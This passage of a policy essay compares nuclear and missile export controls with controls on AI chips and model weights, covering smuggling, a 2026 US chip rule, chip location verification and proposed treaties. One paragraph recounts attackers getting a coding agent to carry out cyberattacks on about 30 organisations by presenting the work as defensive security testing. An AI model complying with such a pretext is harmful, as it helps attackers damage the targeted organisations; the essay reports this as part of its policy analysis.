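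The protocol also requires states to report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment. Albright and Hinderstein thought this would do little against smugglers, because they hide the equipment's purpose and leave the exporting government with nothing accurate to report. They recommended reporting dual-use exports as well. Smugglers often apply for licences for those goods and lie only about the use, which leaves a record that the IAEA could compare with what its inspectors find.

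### After Khan: export laws for every country

SCOPE broke no Malaysian law by making centrifuge parts, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not change that because Malaysia was not a member. In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to criminalize helping terrorists and other private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain effective export controls. A committee reviews governments' reports on their laws, but it cannot punish anyone.

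Nearly every government has sent the committee at least one report, but this is weak evidence of compliance because a government can describe a law it does not enforce. The dates of national laws are more informative. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia only in 2010. Albright and Hinderstein had expected uneven progress because some developing countries would resent an obligation they had not negotiated, and many would need help to write and enforce such laws.

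In July 2025 the Malaysian government used the catch-all provision of its export control law to require a permit for exports and transshipments of American AI chips.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in May 2004 that all its members should have a catch-all control. Many already did, including Germany. In 2003, a German company wanted to export aluminium tubes, supposedly to an aircraft maker in China. Officials suspected the tubes were for North Korean centrifuges and used the control to forbid the export. The company shipped 22 tonnes anyway, the authorities had the cargo taken off the ship in Egypt, and a German court sent the exporter to prison. The officials could act because they already suspected the buyer, whereas nobody suspected the buyer in SCOPE's case.

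The group also had to decide whether to admit countries like Malaysia. Doing so would have brought capable factories under common rules, but South Africa and Turkey had joined without properly enforcing the controls they accepted. According to Albright and Hinderstein, leading members wanted to fix enforcement before admitting more countries. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed replacing the voluntary system with a binding treaty, but governments never adopted one.

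### Stopping cargo at sea

The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in May 2003, dealt with goods that had already left the factory. Participating governments promise to use their existing legal powers to search suspicious ships that are in their ports or waters or fly their flags. The United States also signed agreements with countries that register many of the world's ships, such as Panama and Liberia, to get quick permission to board their ships. More than 100 governments have endorsed the initiative. It has no headquarters or treaty, and it created no new right to seize a cargo like the So San's.

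Albright and Hinderstein credit the initiative with the seizure on the BBC China. John Wolf, formerly the State Department's senior official for nonproliferation, later said the operation was separate and already under way. A clearer success came in 2011, when the US Navy intercepted the M/V Light, a North Korean cargo ship registered in Belize that Washington suspected of carrying missile parts to Myanmar. Belize gave the Navy permission to board, and although the captain refused, the ship turned around and returned to North Korea.

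Governments keep many interceptions secret to protect their investigations, so outsiders can't count the successes. Pollack's count of missile deliveries suggests that the initiative did little to reduce trade in complete missiles. It may have done more to reduce trade in parts, which is harder to count.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a company could generally sell Nvidia's best chips to a local buyer in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, so no official reviewed the sale beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary can add others. The bureau will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and threatens them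 with import restrictions and tighter controls, penalties that Resolution 1540 did not include.

Following an executive order, the rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI". Its "SI semiconductors" are AI chips of the kind the United States has controlled since 2022.

Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licences for the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can keep supplying its own data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. The exemption makes sense if American companies are less likely to divert chips, but an American headquarters is a poor guarantee against diversion. In the largest smuggling case, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Supermicro, a Californian company, directed the orders.

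The rule's other main licence requirement covers remote access, which is the use of chips in a distant data centre over the internet. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that when two members of Congress introduced a bill on the subject in June 2026, one of them accused China of "simply renting what they can't buy". Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the data centres as being in embargoed countries. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

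The bureau attached this condition to the export of the chip, which avoids the question, raised by the letter to Anthropic, of whether using a computer remotely is itself an export. The condition does not cover data centres inside the United States, which can buy chips without exporting anything. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by February 2026, would give the government clearer power over these data centres, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026).

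Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands, so the rule should cover any serious developer that rents its chips in one place.

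A developer might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of 30 data centres. The rule adds up data centres that are networked to work as a single unit. Without such links, the 30 sites would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they could still run a finished model for many users. Tang and Tran report that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might need a threshold ten times lower. Detecting this kind of splitting would also mean comparing accounts, payments and working hours across many customers, most of whom would be innocent.

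The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show their users. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so someone has to check what the customer is running. American inspectors could not do this with exported computers in the late 1990s.

After TSMC's dies turned up in Huawei's processors, the United States required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip. The November rule also leaves some designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Of the reforms, the presumption probably best addresses the failure that prompted it, because it puts the burden on the factory, which can examine the design before making the chip.

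### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to tell, after selling a chip, whether it has gone to a forbidden country. The bill had not become law by 9 December 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote.

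Supporters then tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. The last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that the defence bill includes language from the Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on 8 December that the text had been released and that the House could vote within days. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Putting the licence requirement in law would make it harder for a later administration to drop.

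The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, which could be a location signal from the chip or a periodic inspection. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) claims no legal expertise but makes the sound objection that a company can prepare for inspectors if it knows when they are coming. The Supermicro defendants allegedly did this with thousands of replica servers.

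### How a chip could show where it is

The most demanding option is location verification by "ping". A trusted computer at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the trusted computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. A server in Singapore could expect these results:

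| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | 30 km | 0.3 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Beijing, China | 4,500 km | 45 ms |

If a chip responds within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres from the server and cannot be in China. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer, so a response after 30 milliseconds is ambiguous. The chip could be in Shenzhen or on a slow network in Johor, and a second server in Hong Kong could help determine which.

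Early versions are accurate to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Beijing but not northern Vietnam from southern China, so there will be false alarms and missed cases. Tang and Tran see the signal mainly as a way for a small agency to decide where to look. A chip that stops responding would also be a reason to visit. The replica servers in the Supermicro case would have been hard to pass off under this method, because copying a serial number onto a sticker does not give a replica the ability to sign a reply as the real chip would.

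Location verification would not reveal who is using a chip, so it would not help control who rents chips. It also could not find chips smuggled into China before the requirement took effect, unless their owners installed the necessary software.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia already has software that can indicate which country some of its chips are in, so the basic method is probably feasible, though it would be harder to make it work against a customer who wants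 to cheat.

**Tampering.** A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in a small device in Malaysia that would answer in the chip's place. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which discusses more ambitious security hardware, notes that commercial chipmakers hurry to release new products and seldom design their security features to resist a government. Still, to hide a shipment like Supermicro's, smugglers would have to extract tens of thousands of keys, which is much harder than printing stickers.

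A signal that gives only the country raises little privacy concern, because it reveals little that the buyer has not already told the exporter. Monitoring what customers compute would be far more intrusive, and the specialists Tang and Tran consulted were more cautious about it. Requirements could still expand beyond reporting location. Foster wants a further law under which an advanced chip would need a verified licence before it could connect.

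**Sales.** Foreign customers may avoid chips that send data to an American company, especially if they suspect the chips have a hidden off switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Three companies, however, told Congress that better verification would lead to faster export approvals and larger orders. These companies develop location technology and would benefit from the law, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency summarising an NBC report. Neither side has published evidence of how many buyers would leave.

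### Who does the checking

These rules add to the workload of a small agency. In fiscal year 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $191 million and 500 to 600 staff to control everything from missile parts to AI chips. The alleged Supermicro scheme was worth about 13 times that budget. The bureau carried out about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, and as recently as 2025 one export control officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress has since increased the bureau's funding, but the November rule adds licence applications from five countries.

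Random checks can be useful even when they cover few items. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if testers examine one chip in 1,000 at random, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000, because 1 − 0.999^1000 is about 0.63. By the same arithmetic, if officers checked one per cent of shipments at random, a smuggler who sent 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one visit, compared with 5 per cent for a smuggler who sent five. Large schemes should therefore get a visit sooner or later, as Supermicro's allegedly did. The officer then has to recognise a fake, so better tests during a visit may help more than extra visits.

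Congress is also considering cheaper ways to get information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report violations, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Rewards could matter in a company where compliance staff have doubts and a board member tells them to hurry. Another bill would make federal agencies assess whether the chip controls are working, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Stanton's *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*.

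### Where the trade went next

Tighter controls can lead buyers to change what they buy or where they get it. When European governments tightened their controls in the late 1970s, Khan's buyers could no longer easily get complete inverters, which supply power to centrifuge motors, so they bought the components instead. His network later looked for countries with capable factories and weak export laws, according to Albright and Hinderstein. Other factors also shaped its choices, since Tahir first planned to make the parts SCOPE later produced in Turkey, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

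The new routes were often worse for the customer. Urenco's suppliers had known how to make centrifuge parts, but a company in South Africa tried to make the rotors for Libya and failed. The shift to new routes therefore did not cancel the effect of the controls, although it let the network continue for another two decades.

Chinese AI developers also changed routes. After the United States restricted chip sales in 2022, they bought smuggled chips and rented others abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented chips provided more than twice the computing power of all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If the November rule ended the renting, smugglers could hardly replace that computing power quickly. Smugglers might avoid the five listed countries. C4ADS found chips reaching China through India, which is not one of the five.

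Legally purchased chips are a more likely substitute. The January 2026 licensing policy could let Chinese companies buy almost a million Nvidia H200s, which, according to Tang and Tran, is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. The policy caps sales to China at half the volume shipped to American customers, requires the chips to pass through a laboratory in the United States and makes buyers name any remote users. China's government has limited the trade more than these conditions have, reportedly by approving some imports only if the company also buys Chinese chips. If Beijing relaxed its limits, Chinese companies could replace most of the computing power they rent abroad with chips bought under American licenses.

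## Arguments from the nuclear and missile record to AI

People who expect controls on AI to fail can point to all the countries that got nuclear and missile technology anyway. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear and missile technology reached states that supplier governments were trying to keep it from.
2. It reached them because a determined buyer can defeat export controls.
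3. AI chips and models are like centrifuges and missiles in the ways that matter.
4. Controls on AI chips and models will therefore fail.

Others use the same history to defend controls on AI. They accept that nuclear and missile technology leaked, but argue that controls made buyers wait longer and pay more, that controls on AI will do the same, and that the delay is worth having. This argument also depends on AI resembling the older technologies, so its supporters can't consistently cite the successes of past controls while dismissing the failures because chips and models are different.

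Writers on AI seldom make the pessimistic argument in full. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented", but it bases this mainly on chip smuggling and more efficient AI methods. It recommends more layers of control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls may slow competitors but cannot keep up with a technology that is "cheap to copy".

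Nuclear comparisons are still common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many use that history as a warning or as a source of concepts such as deterrence, which doesn't require the two technologies to be much alike. They would need to be much more alike to support a prediction that AI controls will fail because nuclear ones did.

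### Did determined buyers defeat the controls?

Controlled technology often reached forbidden states because controls were missing or governments didn't want to use them, rather than because someone defeated a control. SCOPE broke no Malaysian law when it made centrifuge parts, and no law prohibited the Scuds on the So San. China's government sold M-11s to Pakistan itself. American officials knew a good deal about Khan but for years put other aims first.

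Determination was not enough for the buyers either. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges but never fed uranium into any of them. Iraq spent ten years trying to build a bomb and had experienced German engineers, but it had no bomb by 1991. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together to get the Condor II missile and failed.

The evidence supports a weaker premise, that a determined buyer can usually get some of what it wants. This implies only that some AI chips and models will get past the controls. The buyer can still end up with too few chips, or with chips it cannot use well.

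The rival argument is also incomplete, because nobody has measured how many years the controls delayed the spread of nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that nuclear controls "likely deserve some credit" for the absence of nuclear terrorism and helped keep the number of nuclear states low. That is probably right, but alliances and a lack of motive also kept many countries from building a bomb. Even Kemp, who thinks nearly any state could now make a basic centrifuge without help, expects controls to slow such a state down.

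### Centrifuges, missiles, chips and weights

AI resembles nuclear and missile technology more in some features than in others, and chips often differ from model weights as much as they do from centrifuges.

| | Centrifuges | Missiles | AI chips | Model weights | Control of AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity needed | Several thousand for a bomb programme | Dozens for a bombardment | Tens of thousands to train a leading model | One copy | Easier for chips, harder for weights |
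| Replacement | Old designs work for decades | Old stocks work for decades | Every few years, to keep up with rivals | With each new generation of models, to keep up | Easier in a race, no easier otherwise |
| Makers | 6 to 59 for each dual-use nuclear item | A few governments sell complete missiles | One to three companies at many steps | A few leading developers, some of which publish their weights | Easier for chips, mixed for weights |
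| Civilian trade | Small for whole machines, large for machine tools | Small for missiles, large for their electronics | Very large | Very large, mostly as online access | Harder |
| Copying | Took Iran about ten years | Took North Korea years, perhaps with Soviet parts | Takes an advanced chip factory | Takes hours or weeks | Easier for chips, harder for weights |
| Know-how to use | A great deal | Some | A great deal for training, but China has it | Little to run a model | Harder |
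| Detection | Plants scatter uranium particles | Satellites see launchers and test flights | Large data centres are visible, small ones are not | Almost impossible | Harder |
| Buyer | Mostly small or isolated states | Mostly small or isolated states | Mainly China | States, companies and criminals | Harder |

**Quantity.** Large purchases are easier to notice than small ones. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) calculates that if 10,000 out of a million exported chips were missing, 229 random inspections would have about a 90 per cent chance of revealing at least one of them. The scheme needs a register of where each chip is supposed to be, and CNAS put the cost of running it at about $11 million a year. This method would not detect a stolen copy of a file.

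AI chips lose their value much faster than centrifuges. In 2007 Iran was enriching uranium with copies of a centrifuge that Khan had stolen in the 1970s. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the best chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them outdated. According to CNAS, the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, a million dollars' worth of chips bought in 2024 would have about a quarter of the computing power of chips bought for the same sum in 2028.

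This helps only if the aim is to keep a competitor behind. Chips bought in 2024 will still do everything they could do then, and better methods will let them do more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how more efficient algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train it.

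Belfield's comparison of manufacturer numbers is the best evidence that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use items, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few friendly governments can agree on a rule. But TSMC made dies for Huawei without realising Huawei was the customer, and Chinese factories are becoming a source of chips that those governments don't control.

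**Civilian trade.** Hardly anyone except an enrichment plant wants 10,000 centrifuge rotors, but any cloud company might want 10,000 AI chips, so a licensing officer has to find out more about who is buying the chips. However, Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips made, so controlling them need not affect the chips used in cars or phones. In this respect they are easier to control than the ordinary electronics found in North Korean missiles.

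**Copying.** *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear equivalent to the release of model weights. Information about how to build a bomb has often not been enough to build one, but published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the enormous amount of computing used to train the model. This is where the analogy is weakest, and it is a strong argument against controls on weights. The argument doesn't apply to chips, because even a perfect copy of a chip's design is of little use without a factory like TSMC's.

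**Know-how.** Libya's engineers could not assemble the machines they had bought, but China has plenty of people who can build data centres and train models. A shortage of skill is therefore unlikely to hold China back as much as it did Libya. Scher roughly estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the most capable AI, which is few enough to monitor under a treaty. Running a finished model takes far less skill than training one.

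**Detection.** Centrifuge plants release distinctive uranium particles, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Chips are not radioactive, so border scanners cannot detect them as they can uranium. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a state with the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, such a cluster would use about 6 megawatts. The work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after five years the same computing would need about 0.6 megawatts.

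The largest training runs are much harder to hide. Belfield expects that one in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses. A state could instead try to train a model across many hidden clusters. Companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, but Kimi K3 has 280 times as many weights, so the method would have to improve a lot before it could replace a large data centre.

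### Who the buyer is

A small, isolated state is the easiest buyer to keep short of chips because it has no advanced chip factory and few engineers, and it would need new deliveries every few years. But if it only wants to use a fairly good model, it can download one.

China is a different kind of buyer from Libya or North Korea. It makes its own chips, has a large market that suppliers want to keep, and can retaliate against countries that restrict it. The Soviet Union is a closer precedent, although China's companies are better at using what they import than Soviet ones were.

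CNAS nevertheless used Iran and North Korea as a "direct analogy" for AI chip smuggling into China in 2023. Both countries built nuclear programmes with smuggled dual-use goods. The researchers expected China's government, companies and armed forces to want AI chips more as AI became more powerful. They thought hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand, would be smuggled that year, and a serious effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year.

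Their prediction of rapid growth was right. CNAS's later median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, far above the tens or hundreds a year that the 2023 paper had set as an ideal limit. But the growth does not confirm the comparison with Iran. Most of the public cases involve commercial dealers and companies, and high prices in China could have attracted them without any state campaign. CNAS also drew a different conclusion from the precedent than pessimists do. It wanted more inspections and a bigger enforcement budget, partly because even successful smuggling costs China more than legal trade would.

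Criminals and spies may not need their own chips or stolen weights to use AI in attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, although only a few of the attacks succeeded. The group got the model to comply by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Export controls on chips had no bearing on this case. Anthropic detected the campaign, but no developer would have been monitoring the attackers if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

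### Different policies for different buyers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes separate policies for rival powers and rogue groups. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. For great powers, the paper relies on deterrence and does not expect export controls to keep them from developing advanced AI. A state that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence would have to expect them to sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking or bombing its data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It also recommends that the United States use AI to become more competitive.

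Their plan uses non-proliferation against terrorists and other rogue actors. It would track chips, guard model weights against theft, and build safeguards that make models less useful for attacks. Chips smuggled into China therefore don't refute the plan. The difficulty is that rogue actors need less than other buyers. A terrorist group needs only one copy of a capable model and enough chips to run it, and it might be able to use a published model.

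The best-known reply to this part of the plan is *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any time, and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Although the frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, the cost of any fixed ability falls. An ability that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer within a couple of years.

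Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, which is a good reason not to expect AI controls to last as long as nuclear ones.

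Supporters of non-proliferation can reply that the frontier is what counts, because defenders with the best models can protect everyone against older ones. Toner accepts that this will sometimes work, but someone still has to build and install the defences. Supporters can also reply that AI may advance so quickly that controls would be needed only briefly. Toner largely agrees and supports keeping new models private for a while, but still disagrees with people who want to indefinitely keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

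Toner's objection is also compatible with controls on China. Chip controls cannot stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but they are a much more realistic way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that regulate AI developers and let an international agency check that they do. A country that failed the checks would lose this access until it complied. The agreement would begin with a register of chips, which might require reports from as few as six companies, and later add random audits and security features built into the chips.

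Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" has a similar design. Hatz summarises its commitments as regulating advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely and denying essential inputs to countries that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+" would allow limited proliferation of advanced AI, with rules on its use.

Critics have made several objections to treaties of this kind, and Belfield answers some of them.

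| Objection | Reply | How good the reply is |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded countries will smuggle chips or make their own | Existing export controls already give them that incentive, and most assessments found little smuggling | The point about incentives holds, but estimates since 2024 have overtaken the one about smuggling |
| The treaty would divide countries into those with AI and those without | Any country could join by meeting the conditions | Partial, because the chipmaking countries would write the conditions |
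| China would see it as hostile | Current controls offer China no route back, and the treaty would | Weaker since the United States began licensing H200s without such a treaty |

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The United States and China may reach a similar understanding about AI, but a chip treaty written by America's allies would look more like the Baruch Plan than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

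If China stayed out, it could also become a supplier. The missile regime restrained most industrial exporters, and North Korea sold to the customers they turned away. Chinese AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and Chinese companies need most of them, so this loophole is not yet large, but it would grow as Chinese factories expanded.

Scher examines a stricter kind of treaty, which would halt work on superintelligence and restrict research as well as chips. It would restrict research because better algorithms would otherwise make up for the missing chips. Small experiments use so few chips that they are very hard to find, but Scher argues that most researchers obey the law and that a ban might cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, a figure he calls speculative. The figure is also a poor guide to what would happen under a government that secretly breaks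 the treaty, since that government would protect its researchers from prosecution.

Speed is a problem for all of these plans. The IAEA had existed for about 13 years before governments settled on a standard inspection agreement. Belfield replies that countries can build the new system in small steps from controls they already have. That approach makes the first steps more likely, but a register of chips will not substitute for an inspection agency.

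### The case for resilience

Some critics would spend less effort on keeping AI from spreading and more on limiting the damage it can do. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling development and access gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that non-proliferation is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint, so a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo it. A society that had relied on controls and neglected its defences would then be badly exposed. They recommend helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix weaknesses in their software, and screening orders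 for synthetic DNA more carefully.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is from computer security. For years, free programs have searched software for flaws far faster than any person could. Attackers can use these programs, but defenders became their main users, because the people who maintain software have better access to it and can repair the flaws they find. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers could bring down major websites before defences caught up.

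They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. That is true of running a published model, but training a leading one still takes tens of thousands of chips from very few suppliers. Their claim that rivals catch up within months is better supported, although Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest closed models at hacking.

A more practical objection to resilience is that organisations are slow to protect themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so many victims had not taken well-known precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs many public bodies to work well together, and that the US government is not good at this. They reply that the work would help against every kind of attack, whichever model the attacker used, while controls would have to become stricter with each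 advance.

The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan describe chip export controls as a modest intervention and accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run. Toner calls the time between a new ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. Limited controls lengthen this buffer, and defenders can use the extra time to build resilience.

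### What a few months are worth

Controls delayed nuclear programs by years, long enough for Argentina to change governments and for Libya's leader to change his mind. Parekh roughly estimates that the American lead in AI was about nine months in late 2026. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that controls on computing may influence "not whether but *when*" an ability becomes available. If they delay it only by months, the benefits have to come quickly to justify the controls.

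In a race between countries, each month of lead matters more when progress is faster. In British tests of attacks on a simulated company network, the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier. If progress was steady, a model nine months ahead would have completed about two and a half times as many steps as its rival. A country that stays nine months ahead keeps that advantage, even though each particular ability soon spreads.

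Fast progress makes the same nine months less useful to defenders, because more new dangers appear while they do a fixed amount of work, such as repairing a widely used program. A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks, but a hospital with old equipment or a government that wants to build vaccine factories may need years. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if several threats arrive together.

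Delay is also less useful for AI safety research. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and he expects ideas about advanced AI to leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. Rivals would then remain close behind, so a developer that postponed its safety research until just before it built a powerful system would have little time to do it.

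Governments have not agreed on which of these purposes the chip controls serve. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there has been "very little clarity" about their goal. Nine months could be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead, but not for one that wants to keep China from ever gaining a certain military ability.

### When one copy is enough

Chip controls can work partially, since halving the number of smuggled chips roughly halves the computing power that smuggling provides. A thief who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, so halving the risk of a leak makes access less likely but does not reduce how much access a leak would give.

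Suppose five developers each have a model that could help someone cause a disaster, and each has the same yearly chance of losing a copy, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that at least one copy leaks.

| Yearly risk for each developer | Within nine months | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 79% |
| 5% | 17% | 54% |

Better security nearly halves the chance of a leak over nine months, but over three years a leak is more likely than not with or without it. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any constant risk. It supports Toner's view that controls on weights can protect a short period of preparation better than they can keep the weights secret permanently.

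A stolen copy of a model is not always enough on its own. Using it on a large scale still takes many chips, and a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Kapoor and Narayanan would put controls on those later steps, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls machine tools even though the basic centrifuge design is public. Hacking has fewer such steps, and a criminal can repeat an attack cheaply until it works.

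If a single attack using a model could kill very large numbers of people, even a small chance of a leak may justify expensive security, and the defences have to be ready before the weights get out. Open release then matters more than theft, because it gives everyone a copy at once. A developer that finds its model could enable such an attack can refuse to publish the weights. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a Chinese company or the Chinese government would probably make that decision.
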